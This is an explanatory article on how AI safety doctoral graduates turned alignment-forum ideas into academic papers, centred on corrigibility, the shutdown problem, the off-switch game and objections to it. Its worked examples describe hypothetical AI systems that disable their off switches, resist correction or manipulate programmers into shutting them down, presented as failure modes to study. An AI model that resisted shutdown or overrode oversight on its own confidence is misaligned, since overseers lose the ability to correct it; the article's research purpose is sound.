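# How safety-focused PhD graduates founded university labs and carried on the practice of turning alignment forum ideas into papers

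## Forum ideas, doctoral training and professorships

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers, users or society intend. Much of the early writing on it appeared on websites, often by people without university posts. Since about 2017, several researchers who earned their doctorates in the first university AI safety groups have become professors and started their own labs. One of those groups is the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Stuart Russell directs at the University of California, Berkeley. A line of advisers and students runs from CHAI and its Berkeley neighbours to MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Carnegie Mellon and Harvard. Another runs from Mila, an AI institute in Montreal, to Cambridge and back.

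These professors did their academic training while many informal ideas about how advanced AI might go wrong were circulating. Their careers depended on papers that other computer scientists would accept. Did they turn the ideas into such papers, and what was lost in the process?

### Alignment forums

The alignment forums are LessWrong, the AI Alignment Forum and similar sites where people post alignment ideas without formal peer review. The AI Alignment Forum opened on 29 October 2018. Its predecessor, the Agent Foundations Forum, dates from about 2015, according to the entry *AI Alignment Forum* on the Effective Altruism Forum. LessWrong's lead developer, Oliver Habryka (2018), wrote in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* that one of the new forum's core goals was to make it easier for newcomers to start on technical research.

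In a 2021 set of questions and answers, *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, the forum's staff explained that only some 50 to 100 members could publish there without a check. Everyone else wrote on LessWrong and hoped that a member would promote the post, or submitted it and waited. Doing alignment research for a living did not guarantee membership. The threshold for content was low, and a thought worth raising with a colleague in the lab was welcome. The forum therefore vetted people more closely than texts, whereas conference reviewers focus on the text and usually do not see the authors' names. By the forum's third anniversary, several hundred researchers had written about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

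The forum's staff called the field "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that its researchers had not yet agreed on their basic questions or on what would count as an answer. The staff thought that journals and conferences might once have been the best remedy, but that a forum offered immediate publication, easy linking and ratings from many readers. Ideas went to the forum rather than to journals partly because many posts were about machines that nobody had built, so nobody could test the ideas by experiment.

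There is some evidence that theory in particular was concentrated on the forums. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), a computer analysis of 2,138 Alignment Forum posts and 707 papers from arXiv, a server where scientists share manuscripts before or without peer review, found that theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work on arXiv. This split is more informative than the raw counts, which overstate the forum's share of the work because a post can be an afternoon's speculation while a paper can take a year.

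Forum users disagreed about whether this was healthy. In the discussion of *Publish or perish*, a post on whether alignment researchers should write for academics, one participant warned that it is easy to mistake forum work for progress when reviewers would quickly find it duplicative or half thought out. Another, who had just left neuroscience, replied that other sciences should copy the forums, because waiting for reviewers slows the exchange of ideas and public comments contain more analysis than private reviewer reports. They can both be right about different posts, since a popular post may draw sharper criticism in two days than a paper draws in three months, but nobody has to read an unpopular one.

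### What machine-learning conferences ask for

Machine-learning researchers submit their main results to large annual conferences, whereas researchers in most sciences publish theirs in journals. The best-known conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. These large conferences reject most submissions. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid papers that year and accepted 5,290, or 24.52 per cent.

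Roughly, reviewers look for a theorem about a precisely defined model or a measured difference in an experiment. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks whether theoretical analysis or experimental results support a paper's claims, and ICLR asks its reviewers much the same question. ICML has reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality separately, and adds that a paper with a high-impact idea must meet the same bar for soundness as any other. This rule matters for alignment work because the usual reason for taking a forum post seriously is that the danger it describes would be enormous if real. At ICML, the size of that danger can raise a paper's significance score but can't make up for a loose argument.

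A commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), a post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, wrote that it is hard to publish in a serious AI venue without either showing that a thing works or using theory to explain something already observed. The commenter admitted to having little data, and the current rules are somewhat looser. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to penalise a theory paper for lacking experiments, and counts a new mathematical framework as a contribution. Its "Concept & Feasibility" category is for ideas too large for one paper to validate, though they still need strong support. ICML takes position papers, which argue for a view about the field and must answer credible opponents, so a forum argument can reach a conference without a model or an experiment.

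Some alignment researchers think there is still a gap between forums and conferences. Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay are setting up the Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue. Its first announcement gave priority to work that needs stricter review than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine-learning conference. A later post on its plans, *An Alignment Journal*, argues that conferences favour short-term capability gains and rely on rushed reviewers, while forums give deep expert scrutiny only to the most popular work. The founders have an interest in finding such a gap, but they are specific about what is missing. *The Alignment Journal*, the 2026 post that introduced the editors, calls for claims that would still matter if any particular model, dataset or benchmark were deleted. Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT is on the first senior editorial board. For most of the period since 2017, though,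 young researchers had no such journal and had to fit their forum ideas to the conferences.

### From post to paper

From here on, "conversion" means turning an idea first set out in a forum post or informal report into a paper with a formal model or experiment, and submitting that paper to peer review. The "source text" is the dated post or report where the idea first appeared. A position paper that only restates a post's argument does not count as a conversion.

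To turn a forum post into a paper, a researcher first chooses a claim, since a long post may contain a dozen and a paper usually has room for one or two. The researcher then defines the claim's terms precisely enough that a stranger could tell when it holds and when it fails, and builds a model in which it can be proved or a test that could show it to be false. The authors then submit the paper and revise it in response to reviews. For ICML 2026, papers were due on 28 January and decisions on 30 April. Between those dates, the authors could answer the reviews, the reviewers could respond once, and the authors could reply once more, each time within 5,000 characters.

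An invented example shows how a forum idea changes as it becomes a paper. Suppose a post warns that an AI system rewarded for looking reliable will learn to hide its mistakes. A student models a bookkeeping program that has made one error and gives it a reward function, the numerical score that a learning system is trained to maximise. Reporting the error scores 0. Concealing it scores 1 if an auditor does not check and −*c* if the auditor does, which happens with probability *p*. Concealment therefore has an expected score of (1 − *p*) − *pc*, which is above zero when *p* < 1/(1 + *c*). With a penalty of 4, the program gains by concealing the error only if the auditor checks fewer than one case in five. A reviewer objects that real systems learn by trial and error and do not calculate expected scores, so the student adds a simulation.

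The paper adds a theorem that points to auditing more often or punishing harder as a remedy. But the auditor in the model checks at random, so if the post's author was worried about a system clever enough to notice when the auditor is looking, the paper doesn't address that worry.

### A test for conversion

It is easy to see forum influence everywhere, because forum writers have discussed almost every way in which an AI system might fail. Five questions keep the claim honest, and they apply in the same form to every lab:

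1. Is there a source text with an earlier date than the paper?
2. Does the paper cite that text or share an author with it?
3. What formal object or experiment did the paper add?
4. Which part of the original claim did its authors drop?
5. Where did they publish it?

The answers to questions 1 and 2 determine the grade of the link. A link is *documented* if an earlier text sets out the same idea and the paper either cites that text or shares an author with it. It is *plausible* if the earlier text exists and the paper's authors probably knew of it, but there is no citation or shared author. It is *absent* if nobody has identified an earlier text, or if the idea clearly came from somewhere else, such as economics or control theory. The other three questions cover how the idea changed when it was turned into a paper, and a paper can have a documented link to a post while keeping very little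 of it.

Dates need checking because researchers often announce a finished paper with a forum post, which is then publicity for the paper and not its source. A missing citation is also weak evidence that a paper had no forum source. The Amsterdam student observed that academics mostly read papers that are at least on arXiv, and tools that follow citations tend to miss forum posts too. The person who built the database in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* started from about 350 papers, collected roughly 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had the AI model Claude read the 3,000 or so that looked most clearly like safety research. The resulting database holds close to 4,000 papers, and its maker says blog posts are under-represented in it. An "absent" grade therefore means only that no link has been found, not that the authors had the idea independently.

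Failed attempts to turn forum ideas into papers are even harder to find. ICML publishes the reviews of accepted papers, but it publishes reviews of rejected papers only if their authors opt in. Anyone who studies the practice through published papers therefore sees mainly the attempts that succeeded.

### From doctoral student to professor

A doctoral student in computer science typically spends five or six years under an adviser, a professor who helps choose the topic, often pays the student from research funds, and approves the thesis. The thesis usually collects several papers the student has already written for conferences. A student who wants to work on a forum idea therefore has to get it past reviewers fairly early, and learns to do this mostly from the adviser.

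Graduates look for a faculty post after the thesis, sometimes with a few years as postdoctoral researchers in between. In *The Academic Job Search*, Rohan Yadav (2026) described going through this search while finishing a doctorate at Stanford. Yadav worked on programming languages and high-performance computing, not alignment, and cautioned that the advice might not apply to other fields. The main stages are common in American computer science. Candidates apply between late November and mid-December with a research statement of about three pages, a teaching statement and three to five reference letters. Departments interview some applicants by video and invite a few to visit for about two days. The main event of the visit is the job talk, a lecture on the candidate's research to a mostly non-specialist audience, and one-to-one meetings fill the rest. Berkeley adds a second hour, for faculty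 only, on the candidate's future research.

Recommendation letters carry great weight in faculty hiring, but some count more than others. When Yadav, then a student member of Stanford's hiring committee, showed some promising applications to the computer scientist Alex Aiken, one of Yadav's advisers, Aiken read only one letter in each, from someone at another institution who had never advised the candidate and so had no obligation to be kind. Candidates meet such people at conferences and on visits, often with a good deal of help from their advisers. Yadav's advisers arranged a tour of talks at other universities in the third year of the doctorate. A candidate from a safety group also needs outside supporters, and has to convince a department where most professors work on something else.

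Luck matters too. Yadav planned to apply to twelve universities, but six were not hiring because research funding was uncertain. Other departments may want only one speciality that year or already have a preferred candidate.

A successful candidate usually gets a tenure-track post, a professorship that becomes permanent after a review, typically within about seven years. From the start, the new professor chooses research topics, has a large say in which doctoral students the department admits, and decides how to spend start-up money and grants. But funders give grants for particular purposes, and both the students' job prospects and the professor's review depend on publications, so a professor can steer a lab towards alignment but not easily towards work that no conference will accept.

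### Lineage and generation

Students can learn how to turn a forum post into a paper by working in a lab, but not by reading a single paper. A paper may contain a definition, a theorem or a dataset, but it seldom explains how its authors picked one claim out of a long post, which versions they discarded, or why they dropped the most interesting part. Students in a lab see those choices being made. They bring in a vague idea, hear why reviewers would reject it, and try again, perhaps a dozen times before they graduate. Those who become professors can then train their own students the same way.

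A lineage is the chain of doctoral advisers and students that links one lab to another. Yadav's search included a short one, since the outside letter came from Saman Amarasinghe, who had advised Fred Kjolstad, who advised Yadav. A lab's generation is its place in the lineage. The founding group is the first generation, labs led by its graduates are the second, and labs led by their graduates are the third. If Amarasinghe's group were the founder, Kjolstad's would be second-generation and any lab Yadav opened would be third-generation. Only doctoral supervision counts, so a year as a postdoctoral researcher does not create a new link. A student with two advisers belongs to two lineages.

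An academic lineage records who supervised whom, but it does not prove that supervisors passed anything on to their students. Students choose their advisers. Someone who has read LessWrong since school may well apply to the one professor in the department who takes it seriously, and would have kept turning its ideas into papers under any adviser. Better evidence would be a student who arrives with no interest in the forums but is turning their ideas into papers by graduation, or a graduate who still does so years later in a department where no colleague does.

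## The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and several other graduates who now run their own labs trained at CHAI, which opened at Berkeley in 2016. *CHAI Progress Report* (Russell, 2022) gives the center's aim as reorienting AI research towards "provably beneficial systems", which people could still control even if the systems made decisions as well as humans or better. Russell wanted to replace what he calls the standard model of AI, in which a machine pursues a fixed objective set by its designers. In his alternative, the machine's objective is to help people bring about the future they prefer. The machine starts out uncertain about what they prefer and treats their behaviour as evidence.

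Russell was already well established in AI. According to CHAI's *Our People*, more than 1,300 universities use the textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig. He supervised Hadfield-Menell's doctorate with two other Berkeley professors, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, and all three had worked on how one agent can infer another's goals. Russell helped define inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of working out a reward function from someone's behaviour. Abbeel developed methods that let helicopters learn aerobatics from demonstrations. Dragan had studied how a robot should move so that an onlooker can tell what it is trying to do. The earliest of this work is older than LessWrong, and it gave students who worried about alignment a set of methods that reviewers already knew.

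By April 2022 the centre had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated faculty, about 30 graduate and postdoctoral researchers (roughly 25 of them doctoral students) and five staff. It had branches at Michigan and Cornell and was funded mainly by donations.

CHAI deliberately sent most of its papers to the most selective mainstream conferences in AI, machine learning and robotics. Russell reasoned that solutions are irrelevant if people ignore them, so he wanted his model to become the normal approach to AI rather than stay inside a "small and cloistered AI safety community".

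From mid-2020 to the end of 2021, CHAI researchers published 54 papers, or three a month. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, counted 32 papers by student researchers alone in the twelve months to April 2023. Because the totals cover different groups, they don't show whether output rose or fell. The 2022 report also lists six students as finishing doctorates, though one of the six jobs it gives, at Oregon State, went to a postdoctoral researcher whose doctorate was from UCLA. Four more students finished in the year to April 2023. Much of the work had little to do with Russell's new model. The featured result in the 2023 report was a way to beat superhuman Go programs with a strategy that would not fool a person. It was one of five papers by Russell on that year's list that appeared at ICML.

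### Assistance games

An assistance game is a model in which a machine helps a person whose preferences it must learn. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the simplest kind in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They began from two defects in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The first is that a robot that watches someone make coffee and adopts that person's reward function will try to get coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by having the robot maximize the person's reward instead. The second, harder problem is that the method assumes people act as if nobody were watching. Someone who knows that a robot is learning from them will slow down, explain things and show it where the spare coffee is.

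The game has two players, a human **H** and a robot **R**, and the following parts:

- a set of states *S*, and a set of actions for each player;
- a rule *T* that gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions;
- a parameter θ that describes the human's preferences and that only the human observes;
- a reward *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ), which both players receive;
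- a starting distribution *P*₀ over states and preferences, which both players know, and a discount factor γ for later rewards.

Both players receive the same reward, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, and nobody has to program either behaviour in.

In the paper's main example, a human and a robot make office supplies. The human's reward for *p* paperclips and *q* staples is θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The human first makes two items. The robot sees them, then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, a slight preference for staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1, so a person who ignored the robot would make two staples. The robot would infer a strong preference and make 90 staples, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each, the human loses 0.02 on their own items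 but gains 4.1 on the robot's. In the best joint strategy, the human does this whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. When both players make a mix, the total is worth 51, which equals the value of making only staples, 92(1 − θ), at the lower limit and of making only paperclips, 92θ, at the upper limit.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that a computer can find the best pair of strategies by solving a planning problem with a single decision-maker, in which the robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about θ. This is much easier than the general problem of two players with private information, though still hard. In a simulated navigation task with 500 randomly drawn sets of preferences, demonstrations designed to teach worked better than expert demonstrations on all three measures. Two years later, *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse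 Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gave a faster algorithm and used it on a cooking task in which the human sometimes waits only to avoid misleading the robot about the recipe. The paper still described the work as far from handling the real world.

NIPS (2016), now NeurIPS, published its reviews alongside the first paper, and they are a rare record of what mainstream reviewers wanted from this kind of work. One asked for an experiment with real data. Another liked the framework but found the proofs "a bit hand wavy" and the results straightforward. A third thought the paper's value depended on how realistic the model was, and wanted a motivating example well before page 6. A fourth called the contribution doubtful and one proof either wrong or unclear. None of these four mentioned risks from advanced AI, although the paper's introduction cites Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence. Hadfield-Menell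 later told Filan (2021), in an interview for a podcast on AI risk, that part of the motivation was to find the limits of how well people can deliberately communicate their goals to a machine, which was "not the kind of thing that you could get through peer review in 2015".

The assistance game gave CHAI's researchers a formal language in which they could restate other people's alignment problems, but it does not count as a forum idea turned into a paper. The paper that introduced it cites work on inverse reinforcement learning, teaching, and the economics of employers and employees, but no forum posts or informal alignment reports.

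### The 2015 corrigibility paper

One of those problems came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky also started LessWrong. On 18 October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a report on "corrigibility", which a workshop at the AAAI conference had accepted for the following January. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, define a corrigible AI system as one that meets at least four demands:

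1. It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive them.
3. It tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports that they have broken.
4. It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it builds new subsystems or modifies itself.

Most objectives give a capable system a reason to fail all four. A system that maximises a utility function *U*, a numerical score for outcomes, will usually get more *U* by continuing to run, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Soares and colleagues studied a small version of this problem, which they called the shutdown problem. An agent acts, the programmers may press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. If nobody presses the button, the agent is scored by its normal utility function, *U*ₙ. If somebody does, it is scored by *U*ₛ,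 which rewards shutting down. If *U*ₛ rewards shutting down too little, the agent will give up some utility to stop people from pressing the button. If the reward is too large, the agent will try to get itself shut down, perhaps by doing something alarming.

One attempted remedy is "utility indifference", which Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of the paper, had proposed earlier. It adds a correction to the shutdown score, equal to E[*U*ₙ | not pressed] − E[*U*ₛ | pressed], where E means the expected value. Both outcomes are then worth the same to the agent, so it has no incentive to influence the button. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, an informal article on an explainer site, sets a stricter goal, an AI with an incentive to keep the switch working even when it can modify itself. The 2015 version does not meet that goal, because an indifferent agent also has no incentive to make sure the machines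 it builds obey a shutdown command.

The correction can also lead the agent to arrange for its own button to be pressed. Suppose the agent scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin is worth 5. The agent could instead build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The correction makes the agent plan as if the button will never be pressed, and with the arm in place an unpressed button means heads, so it values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open.

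*Corrigibility* is an unusual source text because it already had a formal model and six theorems, and a workshop had accepted it. CHAI's contribution was to replace that model with one that a main conference would accept.

### The off-switch game

In November 2016, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues recast the shutdown problem as an assistance game in *The Off-Switch Game*. The final version appeared in the 2017 proceedings of IJCAI, a large general AI conference. *The Off-Switch Game* cites the 2015 paper and calls its own model "similar in spirit" to that paper's shutdown problem. It also cites Stephen Omohundro's 2008 paper on why most goals give machines a reason to preserve themselves, and a 1951 radio talk by Alan Turing, but no forum posts. MIRI hosts the slides for Hadfield-Menell's talk *The Off Switch*, which quote all four parts of the definition of corrigibility before introducing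 the game.

The robot moves first and has three options. It can act at once, which is worth *U* to the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling the human its plan and waiting for the human to either let it go ahead (*U*) or switch it off (0). The robot wants whatever is best for the human, but only the human knows *U*, and the robot knows only how likely each possible value is.

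A rational human lets the plan go ahead when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Because max(*U*, 0) is never less than *U* or 0, deferring is on average at least as good as acting or switching off. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*. Economists know this as the rule that free information never hurts a rational decision-maker. Here the information is the human's decision about the switch.

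Suppose a robot believes its plan is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Deferring to a human who would stop the plan if it were bad has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch working.

People make mistakes, however. Suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *p*, whether the plan is good or bad. The robot now collects +10 in only a share 1 − *p* of the good cases and suffers −10 in a share *p* of the bad ones:

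0.6 × (1 − *p*) × 10 − 0.4 × *p* × 10 = 6 − 10*p*

At *p* = 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting. If the human is less reliable than that, the robot does better to act without asking. More generally, if the robot thinks its plan is good with probability *q*, and *q* is at least one half, acting is worth 20*q* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*q* − 10*p*. The two are equal when *p* = 1 − *q*. So when the stakes are equal on both sides, the robot defers as long as the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot is.

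The paper has a subtler model of human error, in which people slip mostly when little is at stake. They approve a plan with probability π(*U*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*U*/β)), where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the robot's belief about *U* is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its gain from deferring is

Δ = σ² E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| Pr(*C*)

Here π′ is the rate at which approval becomes more likely as plans get better, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. Deferring is therefore worthwhile when the robot is very uncertain and the human can tell good plans from bad. It stops being worthwhile when the robot is confident and the human overrules it more or less at random. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the child a big red off switch.

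Designers can't get around this by making every robot extremely uncertain. In the paper's simulations, exaggerated uncertainty strengthened the robot's incentive to defer but made it less useful, and the loss grew with the number of actions it had to choose from.

For the result to hold, the robot must be uncertain about *U* and also treat the human's choice as evidence about it. If the robot treats the off switch as a random event, being switched off carries no information about *U*, and deferring never beats the better of the other two options. Treating the choice as evidence is the main difference from the 2015 model, in which pressing the button changes what the agent maximises but gives it no information about whether its goal was right.

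### What the game left out

| What a corrigible system must do | Is it in the off-switch game? |
|---|---|
| Tolerate or assist correction and shutdown | Shutdown only, and only with a reliable enough human |
| Not deceive or manipulate | No. The robot always reports its true plan |
| Repair safety measures or report faults | No. The game ends after one decision |
| Pass the property on to subsystems and successors | No. The robot builds nothing |

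The slides show that Hadfield-Menell knew the full list, so the cuts were deliberate. The cuts probably made the paper possible. With one decision and one source of information, the proof takes a few lines, and reviewers could check it more easily than a model of a machine that manipulates its makers. The authors noted that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in the game. They wrote that with other sources, a robot might disable its switch, learn what it needs elsewhere and then decide for itself.

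They did not discuss a passage in the 2015 paper that bears directly on their solution, in which Soares and colleagues considered making an agent uncertain about its utility function and rejected the idea. Soares and colleagues argued that such an agent may change its mind about people's preferences but will still resist correction if the programmers made a mistake in telling it how to learn them. In their example, an agent told to maximise people's internal satisfaction would look into whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would be expected to resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people.

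CHAI's summaries for wider audiences were less careful than the paper. Russell (2017) says on a slide that the human "will only switch off the robot" if that leads to better outcomes, but this is an assumption of the theorem, not a fact about people. In his 2022 report, he says machines built on the centre's principles "allow themselves to be switched off", and applies the qualifier "under some conditions" only to the claim that they are provably beneficial.

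### Carey's objection and the replies

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey turned the passage about drugs into a worked example. He challenged the assumption that the robot's uncertainty is of the right kind. The off-switch theorem holds if the robot's beliefs about *U* are correct given its evidence. Carey asked what happens if there is a bug in the part of the program that interprets the evidence. MIRI supported Carey, who thanked Nate Soares for comments, and the paper later appeared at a 2018 conference on AI, ethics and society.

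In Carey's game, a robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the human or a safe one worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The robot has the correct formula in 90 per cent of cases. In the other 10 per cent, a programmer's sign error makes it calculate 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always prefers it to the safe one, whatever the human says or it learns about θ. One time in twenty, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the human loses 50. This lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases cannot make up the loss, and the average is negative whatever orders the human gives.

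A shutdown button halfway through the game doesn't help, because the faulty robot expects to gain by carrying on. If the programmers hard-code obedience to the button, the human can order the safe action and then shut down any robot that disobeys, which has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. But this works only if the robot can't get around the button. If it can, rewarding it for accepting shutdown makes the robots without the fault shut down too. Making it indifferent to shutdown works if getting around the button would leave it slightly worse off, but fails if that would leave it slightly better off.

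The same weakness appears in the earlier example if the robot is overconfident. Suppose the plan is good with probability 0.6, but the robot's mistaken starting beliefs lead it to estimate 0.99. The human errs 5 per cent of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and deferring 9.4, so it disables the switch. In fact, acting is worth 2 and deferring 5.5. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but its probability is wrong, which is just the kind of situation people build off switches for. Carey concluded that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button" and asked for a small module, simple enough to verify, that would shut a system down even if much of the rest of its program were wrong. Carey thought an assistance game could probably include one.

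MIRI's other well-known objection is that a robot's reason to defer to people fades as it learns. A robot that can learn about people by watching them will eventually have little left to learn from being switched off. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blogger's attempt to explain the dispute in plain language, imagines an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. It is unsure about the colour and would like to learn more, but it has no doubts about the paperclips. The loss of deference does no harm if the robot has learned the right preferences. But if its designers left those preferences out of the possibilities it considers, it will become very confident in wrong ones, which is the same problem Carey raised.

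CHAI researchers had a partial answer to this kind of error. Smitha Milli, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and Russell proposed that a robot should obey orders for a trial period, check whether its model of the human predicts those orders, and keep obeying permanently if the model predicts them poorly. Carey replied with the example of a robot that can't tell two actions apart, one good and one bad. It sees the human take the good one, predicts this perfectly, passes the check, and then takes the bad one every time. The check fails because it can catch only errors that the robot can represent.

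People on CHAI's side then mostly conceded the point and narrowed their claim. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which CHAI lists among its own outputs, accepts that incorrigibility can return when designers specify a system's uncertainty badly. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that assistance games are "first and foremost" an analytical tool. He said building today's systems as solutions to such games would not by itself do much about existential risk, because current methods can't track uncertainty well enough. The games could still show researchers where to work, and he said the area most in need of investment was estimating uncertainty about goals.

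Turning this argument into a paper made it more precise. In 2015 the case against uncertainty was a paragraph about an imaginary drug-dispensing machine. Two years later Carey could say which assumption of which theorem failed, and how large an error it took. People close to MIRI also worked on the game itself. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017), which grew out of a workshop in MIRI's MIRIx programme, worked out what the robot does for any belief and any pattern of human error, and found that the choice depends on only five statistics. The paper criticised the original's bell curves and simple error model as unrealistic.

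### Results since 2024

Others have answered the 2015 paper without using uncertainty. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) propose building AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Soares and colleagues had warned that such a system would manipulate people into pressing the button, but the two philosophers argue that designers can overcome this. Their paper came out in *Philosophical Studies*, so peer-reviewed work on the problem also appears outside machine-learning conferences.

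Researchers studying the off-switch game still dispute the role of uncertainty. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) had the human send the AI messages about their preferences, and allowed for several kinds of limited human reasoning. They proved again that an AI system will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, so the result is compatible with everything Carey said.

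*The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI that chooses at each step whether to act on its own or ask for oversight. The off-switch game is the special case with a single decision, in which the overseer either approves the action or turns the system off. The AI's reason to ask comes from the rewards it has learned for asking and for acting alone, rather than from built-in doubt about what the human wants. The model can therefore handle long tasks, which the 2016 game could not. But a mistake in the learned rewards could remove the incentive to ask, just as a wrong sign did in Carey's example.

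The most recent paper, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), proves a limit on what a robot can infer from watching a person through ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Suppose the robot thinks a person is equally likely to have either of two goals. The true goal has one best move, while the other goal has two equally good best moves, including that same one. The person makes the shared move. Someone with the true goal would always make it and someone with the other goal would make it half the time, so the robot's belief in the true goal rises to two thirds. It can't rise further, however flawlessly the person acts. The paper proposes that the human choose moves that teach the robot the goal, much as the person with a slight preference for staples did by making one of each, and that the robot interpret those moves as teaching.

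## Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT

By July 2020, two CHAI students had professorships lined up, according to CHAI (2020). Jaime Fernández Fisac was starting at Princeton that summer, and Hadfield-Menell, who was lead author on the paper "The Off-Switch Game", would start at MIT in July 2021.

Hadfield-Menell returned to MIT, having earned a bachelor's and a master's degree there. The MIT School of Engineering's notice of the appointment, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, openly gives the new professor's subject as "the value alignment problem in artificial intelligence". It also mentions robot planning and papers on human–robot interaction, which are more familiar engineering topics. By 2026 Hadfield-Menell's MIT home page, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, listed the rank of associate professor, which MIT grants with or without tenure, so the title alone doesn't show that the post is permanent.

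Hadfield-Menell was still modelling alignment problems mathematically at the time of the move. Imbue's *Dylan Hadfield-Menell, UC Berkeley/MIT*, a podcast episode from that period, covers the NeurIPS paper *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In the paper's model, people can tell a machine only part of what they want, and optimising that part helps them at first but later harms them. For example, a news service might score its software on clicks alone. The software would first remove dull stories, and readers would like the change. Once those stories were gone, it could get more clicks only by sacrificing something nobody had told it to protect, such as accuracy.

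The new lab, the Algorithmic Alignment Group, is part of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Its home page lists five themes: value learning, incentives, recommendation, debugging and policy. Hadfield-Menell won a 2022 early-career fellowship from Schmidt Sciences a year after the move. The funder's profile of him, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, defines alignment broadly enough to cover groups of AI systems as well as one person with one robot.

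### What the group publishes

The Algorithmic Alignment Group's publication list has 31 papers dated 2022 to 2025. The table lists each paper once, under the theme that best fits its title and venue.

| Theme | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting, attacking and testing models | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 13 |
| Learning from human feedback | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Contracts and games between agents | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
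| Recommender systems | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Law and policy | 1 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 9 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. A paper on how well image generators imitate human artists counts as law because it appeared at a workshop on generative AI and law. A paper on measuring the cultural values of language models counts as testing, though it could go under feedback. The list also omits a 2024 workshop paper on learning preferences through dialogue by Rachel Ma, a doctoral student in the group since September 2023.

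Even so, the shift is large. Work on models' internals and weaknesses made up more than half of the 2022 list and two thirds of the 2024 list, but only a quarter of the 2025 list, half of which was on law and policy. The lists include no work on contracts, games or recommender systems after 2023.

Most of this pattern reflects the work of two students. Stephen Casper is an author of all 13 papers on interpreting, attacking and testing models, and of 20 of the 31 papers overall. Andreas Haupt is an author of all five on agents and recommender systems. The list shifted towards policy when Casper did, and papers on Haupt's two subjects stopped appearing about a year before he left MIT. The table is therefore a poor guide to what Hadfield-Menell wanted the lab to study. His home page still lists multi-agent structures as one of the group's three areas, alongside the internals of AI systems and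 learning from feedback.

The contracts work is the closest of these to CHAI's style. In *Get It in Writing*, by Phillip Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, learning agents sign contracts that move reward from one to another. Suppose two agents each earn 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 0 and the other earns 4. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now suppose they sign a contract under which a defector gives the other agent 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 4 − 2 = 2, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation. Cooperating with a defector earns 0 + 2 = 2, which is more than the 1 from mutual defection, where the transfers cancel. Without any change to their goals, both agents now do best by cooperating.

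### Forum posts about failures nobody can find

Latent adversarial training is the group's clearest example of taking up a forum idea. In ordinary adversarial training, a standard way to make a model more reliable, developers search for inputs that make the model fail, then train it on them. This does little for failures the search misses.

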